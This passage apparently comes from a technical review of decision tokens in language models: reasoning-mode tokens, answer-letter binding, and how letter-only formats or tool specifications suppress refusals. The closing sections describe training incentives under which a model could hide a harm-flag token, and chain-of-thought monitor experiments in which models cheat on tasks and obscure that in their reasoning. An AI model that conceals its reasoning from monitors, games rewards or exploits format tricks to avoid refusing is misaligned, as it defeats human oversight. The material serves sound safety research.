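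The second stage uses reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The model samples eight replies to each problem. A correct short reply earns a reward of 1, a correct long reply earns 1 − γ, and any wrong reply earns −1, where γ is a small cost for reasoning. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p_S after the short token and p_T after the think token. The expected rewards are then 2p_S − 1 and (2 − γ)p_T − 1, so thinking pays when

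p_S < (1 − γ/2) · p_T

If γ were 0.2 and the model solved a problem 90% of the time with reasoning, thinking would earn more reward on average only if short replies succeeded less than 81% of the time. If the model fails both with and without reasoning, the rewards are equal. The ideal think token therefore reflects how much reasoning would help, which differs from how hard the problem is.

The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reply's reward with the average for its group and makes the tokens of better replies more likely. It averages the loss over all tokens in the reply. With L₀ for the mode token's loss, L_t for the loss on each of the T tokens after it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model left out, the objective for one reply is

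L₀ / (T + 1) + Σ L_t / (T + 1)

The weight on the mode token thus depends on the length of the answer. It is 1/501 before a 500-token answer and 1/10,001 before a 10,000-token answer, so the model learns about twenty times more slowly from its use of the think token. When Fang and colleagues trained a model with this objective, it almost stopped using the think mode. Within 120 updates, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 replies in each batch were long. A short answer may still have followed every short token, but the model chose that token for easy and hard problems alike.

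Fang and colleagues therefore separated the two losses:

α · L₀ + Σ L_t / T, with α = 1/1000

Setting α to 1/1000 gives the mode token about the same weight as it would have before a 1,000-token answer under the old objective. The new objective differs mainly in giving the token the same weight in both modes. With this objective, the share of long replies first rose, because they were more accurate, and then fell as the short replies improved.

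A much larger α of 0.5 made the model settle on a mode sooner. Fang and colleagues warn that the model can then sort problems by how well short replies did early in training, before those replies improved. The token would then reflect the model's earlier ability rather than its current one.

### Difficulty or question type

The trained model emitted the think token for 13% of the school word problems in GSM8K, 26% of the problems in Minerva Algebra, 52% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and all the problems in AIME 2024, a harder competition. Within MATH-500, the probability of the think token ranged from almost 0 to 1, with many values in between. The example with the lowest probability was a simple computation, while the one with the highest required more understanding and logical reasoning.

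Fang and colleagues call this choice well calibrated based on a spread of probabilities and a few examples, which are not enough to establish it. A model that had only learned to choose reasoning for wordy problems with several conditions could produce the same spread. Testing calibration would require running every problem in both modes and checking whether the think token is more likely where reasoning helps more.

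They also tested a separate 7-billion-parameter model that evaluated each question and sent it to either a reasoning model or an ordinary one. On GSM8K, this router was slightly more accurate than the trained model (85.9% against 84.2%) and used reasoning on only 2% of problems. On AIME 2024, it chose reasoning for 47% of problems and reached 16.7% accuracy, against the trained model's 27.3%. The comparison is rough because the router's two models differ from the trained model's two modes. Still, the separate router did at least as well on easy problems, and the trained model's advantage appeared on the hardest ones.

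Later models show a similar pattern. In *When2Think* (2026), the share of MATH-500 replies with reasoning rose from about 0.2 at the easiest of five difficulty levels to over 0.7 at the hardest. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) also reports more thinking at higher levels. But these levels describe how hard a problem is in general, and different problems may be hard for a particular model.

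Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used linear probes to predict human difficulty and model difficulty on the same competition problems. They measured human difficulty from the results of students who had sat the tests, and model difficulty from how often each model succeeded over repeated attempts. The probes used activations from before the model wrote anything. The table gives the probes' rank correlations across five models and settings, and those for a baseline that used only the words of the problem.

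| What is predicted | Probe on the activations | Words of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 |
| The model's own success rate | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 |

The activations therefore carry a strong signal of how hard people find a problem, though much of that information is also in the problem's wording. The signal of the model's own success is weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the reasoning effort rose from low to high. Noise may explain some of this weakness, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated this model's success rates from only five attempts per problem. An earlier study by Lugoloobi and Russell, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), found a similar contrast but compared different sets of problems.

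GPT-OSS-20B also wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A think token could likewise correlate strongly with an internal signal of how hard people find a problem, but only weakly with whether the model needs to reason. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not study a model that chooses whether to reason step by step, so this remains untested.

In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of a chosen token against the model's own success. They made the model write eight replies per problem in each mode, then used the number of correct replies to train only the mode token. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probability of the short mode tended to correlate with correctness, but they describe the signal as "weak and dataset dependent".

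Their accuracy figures for Qwen3-8B can also be compared with what random selection would give. If the model used thinking mode on the same share of problems, but chosen at random, its expected accuracy would be the average of its accuracies with thinking forced on and forced off, weighted by the share of problems in each mode. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Test | Always short | Always think | Share with thinking | Expected if chosen at random | Chosen by the token |
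|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.1 | 96.6 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 90.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.4 | 74.4 | 56.4 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 42.5 |

On MATH-500, the token switched reasoning on for problems where reasoning helped. On the two AIME tests, it did no better than a random choice, even though always reasoning would have raised accuracy by more than 20 points. The accuracies with reasoning forced on or off were measured on the model before training, but training lowered them by only about one point on average.

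Kim and colleagues also counted wrong choices of mode on MATH-500 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, treating every wrong answer as a wrong choice. At one threshold, they list 4 problems that the model got wrong without reasoning as ones where it should have reasoned, and 77 that it got wrong with reasoning as ones where it should not have. This assumes that the other mode would have solved every one of them, which is implausible, and they give an example that neither mode solved.

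Choosing a mode is difficult partly because the model must choose before it has worked on the problem. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of making this choice for models not trained to make it. Asking a model whether it needed to reason often failed. Methods that used the model's internal states or output probabilities generally did better but were unstable across models and tests.

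### No-think answers that contain reasoning

When the token is imposed, the model can follow the required format and still reason. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a reasoning mode. The table shows the results on AIME 2024, including how many reflection words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", appear across all answers.

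| Model and mode | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, think | 63.3% | 11,394 | 12,184 |
| Qwen3-8B, no-think | 24.0% | 4,062 | 184 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7% | 1,729 | 0 |

No-think mode makes answers much shorter and leaves the block reserved for reasoning empty. But in one example the model worked through the problem in the visible answer and wrote "Wait — this is not correct". A second language model, used as a judge, flagged reasoning outside the block in 92% to 100% of the no-think answers from three Qwen3 models.

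The judge's figures are weaker evidence than they seem that think-mode behavior carries over into the no-think mode, because the prompt in the published example asks the model to "reason step by step". The model may write a worked solution in its answer because of that request, and ordinary chat models also write such solutions. Reflection words are a more specific sign of carryover.

The best evidence of leakage comes from models that Wang and colleagues trained from the same base model. One learned only from direct answers, and another learned from a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. On MATH-500, the first averaged 430 tokens per answer and wrote no reflection words. The second, in no-think mode, averaged 2,971 tokens per answer and wrote 64,622 reflection words in total, but it was also far more accurate (77.4% against 53.1%). On AIME 2024, the mixed model wrote only one reflection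 word in no-think mode, so leakage varies with the problems. In a similar comparison, using more data and training on reasoning before mixing the modes cut the average no-think answer on MATH-500 from 1,086 to 586 tokens and barely changed accuracy.

Imposing a no-think mode can make a model's output longer. Tan and colleagues filled in the reasoning block in advance so the model would go straight to its conclusion. On AIME 2025, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average output from 15,024 tokens to 1,352, but it raised the average for a 32-billion-parameter model in the same series from 11,155 to 13,933.

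Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking switched off or at its lowest setting. A judge model marked an answer as containing explicit inference only if a step such as a deduction or calculation appeared before the final answer. The table shows the share of answers with explicit inference.

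| Kind of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, and told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

The type of question affects how often responses contain explicit inference, even when the underlying problem is the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice problems as yes-or-no and open-ended questions, and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The share of responses with explicit inference was 37% for the yes-or-no version, 87% for the original and 90% for the open-ended version.

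Suppressing this text with the strict instruction lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 percentage points but hardly changed it on yes-or-no questions. In four models, starting the reply with "The answer is" cut open-ended accuracy from 83.8% to 32.8%. The models therefore often needed the steps they wrote in no-think mode to answer correctly. On open-ended problems, the no-think setting seems to move much of the reasoning into the answer instead of removing it.

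### Separate weights for each mode

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Path-Lock Expert* that leakage persists because both modes use the same weights. Their design gives every layer two MLPs, one for each mode, and shares the rest of the network, including attention. The last mode token in the prompt determines which MLPs the model uses for the whole reply. Training examples of one mode don't change the other mode's MLPs.

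They compared this design with ordinary fine-tuning from the same Qwen3-4B checkpoint. The table shows the no-think results on AIME 2024, with the released hybrid Qwen3-4B for reference.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Reflection words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released hybrid model | 23.3% | 12,506 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 |
| Separate MLPs | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |

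Separate MLPs reduced reflection words by a factor of 17 and halved answer length, while accuracy in think mode stayed at about 60%. The mode token determines which weights the model uses, so by design it has a causal effect on the computation.

The model may still reason on the no-think path, since an answer of 4,101 tokens to a competition problem is too long to be a direct answer. The no-think training examples came from a larger model in no-think mode, and the researchers had removed any that contained reflection words. The model may therefore have learned to write worked solutions without "wait" or "hmm". The released hybrid model used even fewer of these words in answers three times as long, so counting them can be a poor way to measure reasoning.

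### Reasoning that the model does not write out

A model might also do some of the computation it learned from written reasoning without writing any steps. Veselka (2026), in *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, trained two models to answer questions about long documents. In 95% of the main training examples, the prompt contained a control token and the reply began by listing evidence from the relevant pages. The other 5% had neither the token nor the list.

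Veselka then blended the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = original weights + α · (trained weights − original weights)

With α at 0.5, the Mistral model wrote out its reasoning on 77% of questions and averaged 1,637 tokens. With α at 0.25, the visible reasoning disappeared and the average fell to 132 tokens, but the score on the MMLongBenchDoc benchmark was almost the same (47.5 against 47.6). Veselka tested whether the control token still mattered in the blended models. The comparison model was a version trained on the same answers without the reasoning.

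| Training data | Control token in the prompt | Qwen score | Mistral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers | Yes | 55.8 | 47.5 |
| Reasoning and answers | No | 52.4 | 45.4 |
| Answers only | Yes | 51.4 | 42.4 |
| Answers only | No | 52.2 | 43.0 |

The token improved scores only in models that had learned to associate it with reasoning. Veselka concludes that these models carry out a compressed form of the reasoning when the token is present. The scores fit this account, but a simpler explanation is that most of the training examples contained the token, so prompts without it are less like the training data. That could lower scores even if the models do no hidden reasoning. On a variant of the benchmark, removing the token also made almost no difference to Mistral's score (49.3 against 49.2). Veselka acknowledges that the evidence is behavioural and does not identify a mechanism.

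*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) measured how strongly the internal states of Qwen3-4B change as it generates text. On a set of hard science questions, the changes were largest in no-think mode, where the outputs were shortest. The researchers suggest that the model compresses its reasoning into fewer tokens. However, larger changes per token do not show that the model performs the same steps as in thinking mode, and accuracy was substantially higher with thinking on.

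The opposite mismatch can also occur, where the token is present but the computation it stands for contributes little. Veselka trained another version of Mistral on reasoning written by a larger Qwen model. This version scored 45.0 with the control token and 44.3 without it, so switching on the reasoning mode barely changed its score.

This problem is particular to mode tokens. A reader can see whether a refusal follows a [refuse] token, but think and no-think tokens name a computation, and a reader can check only the format, such as whether the reasoning block is empty. The model can follow the format while reasoning in the answer instead, reasoning without writing it down, or writing reasoning that makes no difference to the result. A block of the right length is therefore not enough to show that the model's behaviour agrees with the token.

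A direct test would use problems with known intermediate results, such as a two-step sum. A researcher would impose the no-think token, require a single number as the answer, and check whether a probe can read the intermediate result from the activations. The researcher would then replace that result with one from another problem. If the final answer changes to match, the model is still computing the step that the no-think token was supposed to switch off.

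## Answer letters in multiple-choice tests

Whoever writes a multiple-choice test fixes the possible decision tokens, which are the answer letters. Many evaluation programs do not even let the model write a reply. They read the probabilities of the permitted letters at the decision position and rescale them to add up to one:

score(A) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters always produces an answer. Suppose "I", as the first word of a refusal, has a probability of 0.90, A has 0.002, and the other three letters have 0.001 between them. The score for A is then 0.002 / 0.003, or 0.67, although the model was probably about to refuse.

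Unlike [refuse], which has a fixed meaning, a letter such as B stands for a different answer in each question, so the model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter.

### Choosing an option and binding it to a letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They used 2,365 school science questions with four options each, and an easier task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it. Every prompt lists the options on separate lines and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token is the letter.

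Their first probes read the state at the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. The probes were weak in early layers and improved through the middle of the network. Without retraining, they also identified the right colour every time in the easier task, from layer 12 onward in Llama and layer 20 onward in Qwen.

A second probe predicted which of the four options was the winner, using positions after the last option. At the line break that ends the list, the probe could identify the winner in the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", its accuracy stayed low until the later layers, then rose sharply. The second option was always B in the training questions, so the probe could have learned either the option's position or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, kept the options in the same order, and tested the probe without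 retraining it.

| What the probe's prediction should match | Line break after the last option | Just before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | Accurate in the middle layers | Fails |
| Letter of the right option | Fails in every layer | Nearly perfect in the late layers |

The models therefore represent something like "the second option" before they reach the answer cue, and the letter only just before they write it.

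To find out which of these signals affects the answer, Wong and colleagues took two versions of a question with different correct letters. They copied the part of the state that the winner probe reads from one run into the other:

x′ = x + P(x_source − x)

Here P keeps only the directions the probe uses. The effect is the fraction of the difference in the source letter's logit that the intervention restored, where 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. The effect was negligible at the end of the option list and at the word "Answer", but rose sharply at the opening bracket, where it exceeded 1. The late letter signal therefore controls the output, but the early winner signal does not seem to control it directly.

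A second intervention changed only the correctness score at the line breaks after individual options. Giving a wrong option the score of a right one restored 75% to 87% of the logit difference in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen. When Wong and colleagues instead matched options by their content, the effect was close to zero in three of four tests. They take this as a sign that the score is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that matching by content replaces one high score with another, so the intervention changes little.

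These results are good evidence that the models judge the options before attaching a letter, but weaker evidence that they settle on a single winner before the answer cue. A model could store four separate scores and compare them only when it reaches "Answer: (". The early winner signal would then be a by-product. The probes' labels are also the correct answers, which match the model's own choices only when it answers correctly.

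Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) had already found the late step in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They copied whole states at the last position between prompts with different correct letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, copying the state at layer 24 of 32 switched the letter, and later layers made it more probable. With unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the states of two models sometimes favoured A, B, C or D at first and switched to the prompt's own labels only in a late layer. This is expected if binding an answer to its label is a separate step that can happen after the choice.

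### A right choice with the wrong letter

If choosing an answer and matching it to its letter are separate steps, a model can choose the right answer but give the wrong letter. In this invented example, the question is which planet is closest to the sun, and the letters are shuffled.

| Position | Letter | Option | Internal score for the option | Logit of the letter | Probability among the four letters |
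|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Venus | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | A | Mercury | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | D | Mars | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 4 | B | Earth | −2.0 | 3.8 | 0.63 |

The model clearly favours Mercury, the second option. The second option is usually labelled B, and the model follows that usual labelling instead of the labels in the prompt. It writes B, which is Earth's label here, so the test records Earth as its choice, although Earth has the lowest internal score.

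Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. With YES and NO as the answers, Qwen3-4B's logit difference separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.979. With B for valid and A for invalid, the AUROC fell to 0.03 in one ordering of the options. Reversing the sign of the logit difference would turn that 0.03 into 0.97, so the verdict had reached the output but was attached to the wrong letters.

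An emitted token can also fail to reflect a model's verdict without any binding error. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of which should have been NO. A probe separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.964. The logit difference separated them with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was shifted so far towards YES that it never crossed zero. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was therefore in the token's logits, and comparing the probe only with the emitted answer would have missed this.

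Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on models' internal states, one to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, the first probe was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On four of five knowledge tests, the difference was under one point. Shifting the internal states so that the second probe's prediction matched the first's raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%.

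Binding errors probably do not explain most of this gap, because they should also have lowered scores on the knowledge tests. The probe may have partly learned what correct answers in TruthfulQA tend to look like, since it was trained on that benchmark's answers.

Binding can also fail without answer letters. In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. When the models answered wrongly, a probe still found the right action in about 32% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the listed actions. Steering towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 points on average. The probe did not find the right action in most failures, so when a model answers wrongly, the right answer is often not readable.

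### Refusal in open-ended and letter form

In all of these cases, the permitted answers included the right one. In a test of hazardous knowledge, however, a model might decline to answer, and no letter stands for declining. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers gave each question to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both in its original form and in an open-ended form without options.

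The models refused many of the open-ended questions, Llama much more often than Qwen, but almost none of the same questions in multiple-choice form. In that form, they were about as accurate on the questions they had refused as on the rest. A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether it would share it with a user who asked directly.

To see when each response forms, the researchers used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a learned correction for each layer. They tracked the probabilities of the correct letter and the model's usual refusal opener. The opener was a reliable sign of refusal, since it began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

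| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Letter form: the correct letter's probability jumps | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Open-ended form: the refusal opener's probability builds up | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

In letter form, the refusal opener stayed near zero at every layer, even for questions the model usually refused. However, the lens could have missed a refusal signal that appeared in the middle layers and then faded. The researchers trained a separate lens for each format to predict the model's final output, and in letter form that output is almost never a refusal.

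The refusal direction provides a more independent measure. At layer 11 of Llama, the open-ended questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. In letter form, the same questions had a similarity of about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. In Qwen, the similarity was also lower in letter form, but the difference was small and noisy.

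A change in layout alone could lower these values. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. The probe classified 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were laid out like a benchmark. This share fell to 7.2% when the training data separated layout from purpose.

But a shift due only to layout should affect all questions about equally. In open-ended form, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was higher for questions that Llama refused more often. This pattern disappeared in letter form, where the direction no longer distinguished the questions Llama would refuse from those it would answer. This suggests that the format did more than shift the baseline.

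To test whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal, the researchers also removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters' logits in Llama. The correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the refusal opener's rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. The same test in Qwen did not bring back refusal.

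The Llama result could occur without any change in the refusal signal. Suppose the four letters together had a probability of 0.97 and the refusal opener had 0.0075. If removing the heads lowered the letters' odds against every other token by a factor of eight, the softmax would give the other tokens a larger share. The correct letter would fall to 0.64 and the opener would rise to 0.05, as in the experiment. A test of whether refusal itself recovered would have to compare the opener with other non-letter tokens.

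The most informative experiment varied the instructions. When the prompt listed the options and described the task as multiple choice, the probability of Llama's refusal opener was roughly 0.34 to 0.52 on questions it usually refused. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced this to about 0.05 with each of the three wordings tested. The letter-only instruction therefore suppresses refusal much more than listing the options does.

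### A missing option or a changed state

A set of tokens can't show a state that none of the tokens represents. If a model is about to refuse and the test compares only A, B, C and D, the scores won't show the refusal. Alternatively, the multiple-choice format may change the model's state so that it is no longer about to refuse, and the scores look the same in both cases.

In some older tests, scoring hid the model's refusals. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the answer the model wrote out. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject of the MMLU knowledge benchmark, yet its letter probabilities still produced a score. On opinion questions, the letter and the written answer disagreed in up to 66% of cases, partly because of refusals.

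Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, propose checking for this problem by measuring *option mass*, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens before rescaling. In one test, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, allowing only five numbers as answers. Qwen3-4B was nearly always about to answer the quoted question instead, and the median option mass was about 10⁻¹⁵. Across three Qwen3 models, the rescaled forecasts were no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Starting the reply with the first words of a forecast raised the AUROC to 0.62.

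A score may be unreliable when the answer options have little total probability, but it can still be useful. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" had almost no probability, but comparing the two still predicted whether the model's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.66.

The WMDP result is not a scoring error of this kind. The researchers looked at the whole vocabulary, so a refusal could have come first, but the most probable token was almost always a letter. This finding and the refusal direction suggest that Llama-3.1-8B's internal state changed. Qwen3-8B's behaviour clearly changed, but the internal evidence is too weak to conclude much. The study measured refusal, not recognition of harm, so both models may still represent the questions as hazardous. Adding a letter for declining would give the models a way to refuse within the options, but it might not restore the refusals.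 Models can also choose an added option for other reasons, as they did with "Unknown" in the logic problems.

Evidence from a different format makes it more plausible that the model's internal state changes. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a full set of tool instructions and descriptions to the prompt, with the descriptions in the structured format that software uses. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 58% to 3%, although the model could still reply in ordinary words. The refusal direction from ordinary chats separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chats and 0.740 with the tools present. Rewriting the same descriptions as plain text raised the AUROC to 0.885. It was 0.916 for a chat prompt of similar length, so length was not the main cause of the drop.

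About half of that fall may come from using a direction that no longer fits. When Pan and colleagues computed a new direction from prompts with tools, its AUROC was 0.834. The rest appears to be a real loss of separation. Steering against the change caused by the structured format made the model refuse more often.

It is unclear which explanation applies to larger models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave leading models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Their safety scores differed between the two forms by about 5 to 20 percentage points on tests of bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A program extracted the answer letters, while another model judged the open-ended answers, so Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to a difference in the models' underlying safety.

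## How training can separate a token from the state behind it

The disagreements described so far appear in models whose training is finished, but further training can create new ones. *Decoupling* is a change, usually from training, after which a token and an internal signal that used to agree no longer do. Training can cause it by changing either the state at the decision position or the decision token's output vector, because the token's probability depends on both.

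### Two ways to lower a probability

In the two-token formula from the first section, p = sigmoid(w · h), where h is the final state and w is the output vector of [refuse] minus that of [respond]. Let y be 1 if a training example calls for [refuse] and 0 if it calls for [respond]. The usual loss is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit difference w · h is p − y, so the chain rule gives

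gradient for w = (p − y) h

gradient for h = (p − y) w

Training subtracts a small multiple of each gradient. The first gradient changes how the model reads the state, and the second passes back through the layers and changes the weights that produce the state. Both updates shrink to zero as p approaches y, regardless of which did more to bring p close to y. The loss contains no term for agreement between the output and a signal in the middle of the network.

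Suppose a request has a logit difference of 2.2, so [refuse] has a probability of 0.90, and a developer fine-tunes the model to answer requests of this kind. Fine-tuning can lower the difference to −1.4, and the probability to 0.20, by changing w alone. The state and every probe's score then stay the same, even though [refuse] is now less likely than not.

Some training methods leave the output vectors fixed, so the state has to change. Even then, the last layers can subtract something along w, and a probe on the middle layers would detect no difference. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the harm signal largely intact.

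A researcher with both versions of the model can test whether training changed the state, the readout or both by running the same prompts through each version and applying each version's output vectors to the other's states. If the new vectors give −1.4 on the old state and the old vectors still give 2.2 on the new one, the change comes entirely from the readout.

### Shifts and rotations

Whether an operator can repair the token depends on how training changed w. In this invented example, each state has three numbers: a harm signal, a measure of how formal the wording is, and a constant 1. Before training, w is (1, 0, 0.2). One kind of training changes only the weight on the constant, giving (1, 0, −3.4). Another moves the weight on the harm signal to the formality measure, giving (0, 1, −0.4). Each cell gives the logit difference, with the probability of [refuse] in brackets.

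| Request | State | Before training | After a shift | After a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | (2, −1, 1) | 2.2 (0.90) | −1.4 (0.20) | −1.4 (0.20) |
| A phishing message | (1, 0, 1) | 1.2 (0.77) | −2.4 (0.08) | −0.4 (0.40) |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | (−1, −2, 1) | −0.8 (0.31) | −4.4 (0.01) | −2.4 (0.08) |
| A pie recipe | (−2, 0.5, 1) | −1.8 (0.14) | −5.4 (0.005) | 0.1 (0.52) |

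The two kinds of training have the same effect on the bomb request. The shift lowers every logit difference by 3.6 and keeps their order, so the differences still separate the two harmful requests from the two harmless ones with an AUROC of 1.0. An operator can recover the original decisions by adding the 3.6 back or by lowering the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.03. The small model that answered YES to every logic question had this kind of problem, which is why moving its threshold helped so much.

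After the rotation, the AUROC is 0.5. Changing the threshold or rescaling the probabilities can't fix this, because their order now depends on the wording. The harm signal is still in the state, but recovering it requires a new readout, which amounts to training a probe.

### Three incentives

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward for what the model writes instead of a label for each token. For a given request, let R₁ be the average reward when the model emits the token and R₀ the average reward when it doesn't. The expected reward is pR₁ + (1 − p)R₀, and its slope with respect to the logit difference is

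p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Training therefore makes the token more likely wherever emitting it increases reward, whether or not the token is accurate. The table compares how three incentives push the logit of a token meant to mark harm. A positive number means the incentive raises the logit.

| Incentive | Harmful request, p = 0.90 | Harmless request, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for inaccurate tokens | +0.10 | −0.01 |
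| Reward for the task alone, which the token does not affect | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of 1, lost if the token appears and the system blocks the answer | −0.09 | −0.01 |

A loss that penalizes inaccurate tokens is the least likely to separate a token from the state behind it. The loss moves p towards the share of similar cases in which the label is 1, so the token should come to agree with any internal signal that predicts the label, but not necessarily with other signals. A reward for accuracy is cruder. If token 1 is correct with probability q, the reward gap R₁ − R₀ is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is positive whenever q is above one half. Training then pushes p towards 1 both for a request with q = 0.95 and for one with q = 0.60, so the emitted tokens can remain accurate while their probabilities become useless for ranking requests.

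A reward based solely on the task keeps a token informative only if emitting it changes the outcome. The think token in *Thinkless* does so because reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Fang and colleagues also gave the token its own term in the objective so that long answers would not dilute its training signal. If the developer's software removes a token before scoring the reply, and the token doesn't affect the text after it, the reward neither encourages nor discourages it directly. But the model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so updates made for other reasons can still change when it emits the token. The token can then stop reflecting the state behind it, although the reward does not favour that result.

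Training most favours separating the token from the model's internal state when it penalises what follows the token. The pressure against the token is about nine times stronger on the harmful request than on the harmless one. This shrinks the gap between the two requests, and the token loses most of its usefulness on the requests it was meant to flag. The reward gives the model no comparable reason to lose its internal harm signal, which it may need to write a relevant answer.

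The model can also avoid the penalty by changing its answer. Suppose a harmful answer gets a reward of 1 if the system lets it through and 0 if the system blocks it, while a safe answer gets 0.6. When the token's probability on harmful answers is 0.90, those answers get an average reward of 0.10, and training favours the safe answer. Once the token's probability falls below 0.40, harmful answers get the higher average reward. Training changes the answer and the token at the same time, so the result depends on which changes first. Concealment is more likely when the safe answer's reward is low or the model rarely produces that answer.

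### Penalties on written reasoning

No published experiment appears to have trained a decision token under these three incentives while tracking an internal signal. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT), which developers check with a second language model called a monitor. These experiments apply to decision tokens only by analogy. A red flag token might be easier to separate from the internal state than written reasoning is, because its training teaches the model to continue as if the flag were absent, while a [refuse] token might be harder to separate because the reply depends on it.

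In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to exploit the reward. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025).

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested the effect of the reward in more detail. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks, each with a built-in way to cheat. In one set of runs, the reward covered only the task. In another, it also covered reasoning that the monitor judged free of cheating. A third set added a reward for coupling, described below. For each of the three rewards, in that order, the last column gives a judge model's score from 0 to 4 for how completely the reasoning led to the answer.

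| Task | Way to cheat | Monitor's accuracy, task reward alone | Monitor's accuracy, monitor reward added | Completeness of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python programs | Hard-code the answers to two visible tests | No sharp drop reported | Falls | 0.8 / 1.7 / 2.6 |
| Hard mathematics problems | Answer with any negative number | Drops sharply | Falls further | 2.1 / 3.3 / 3.3 |
| Translating theorems into Lean, a formal language | Write a trivial statement that compiles | Drops sharply | Falls further | 1.0 / 1.0 / 2.5 |

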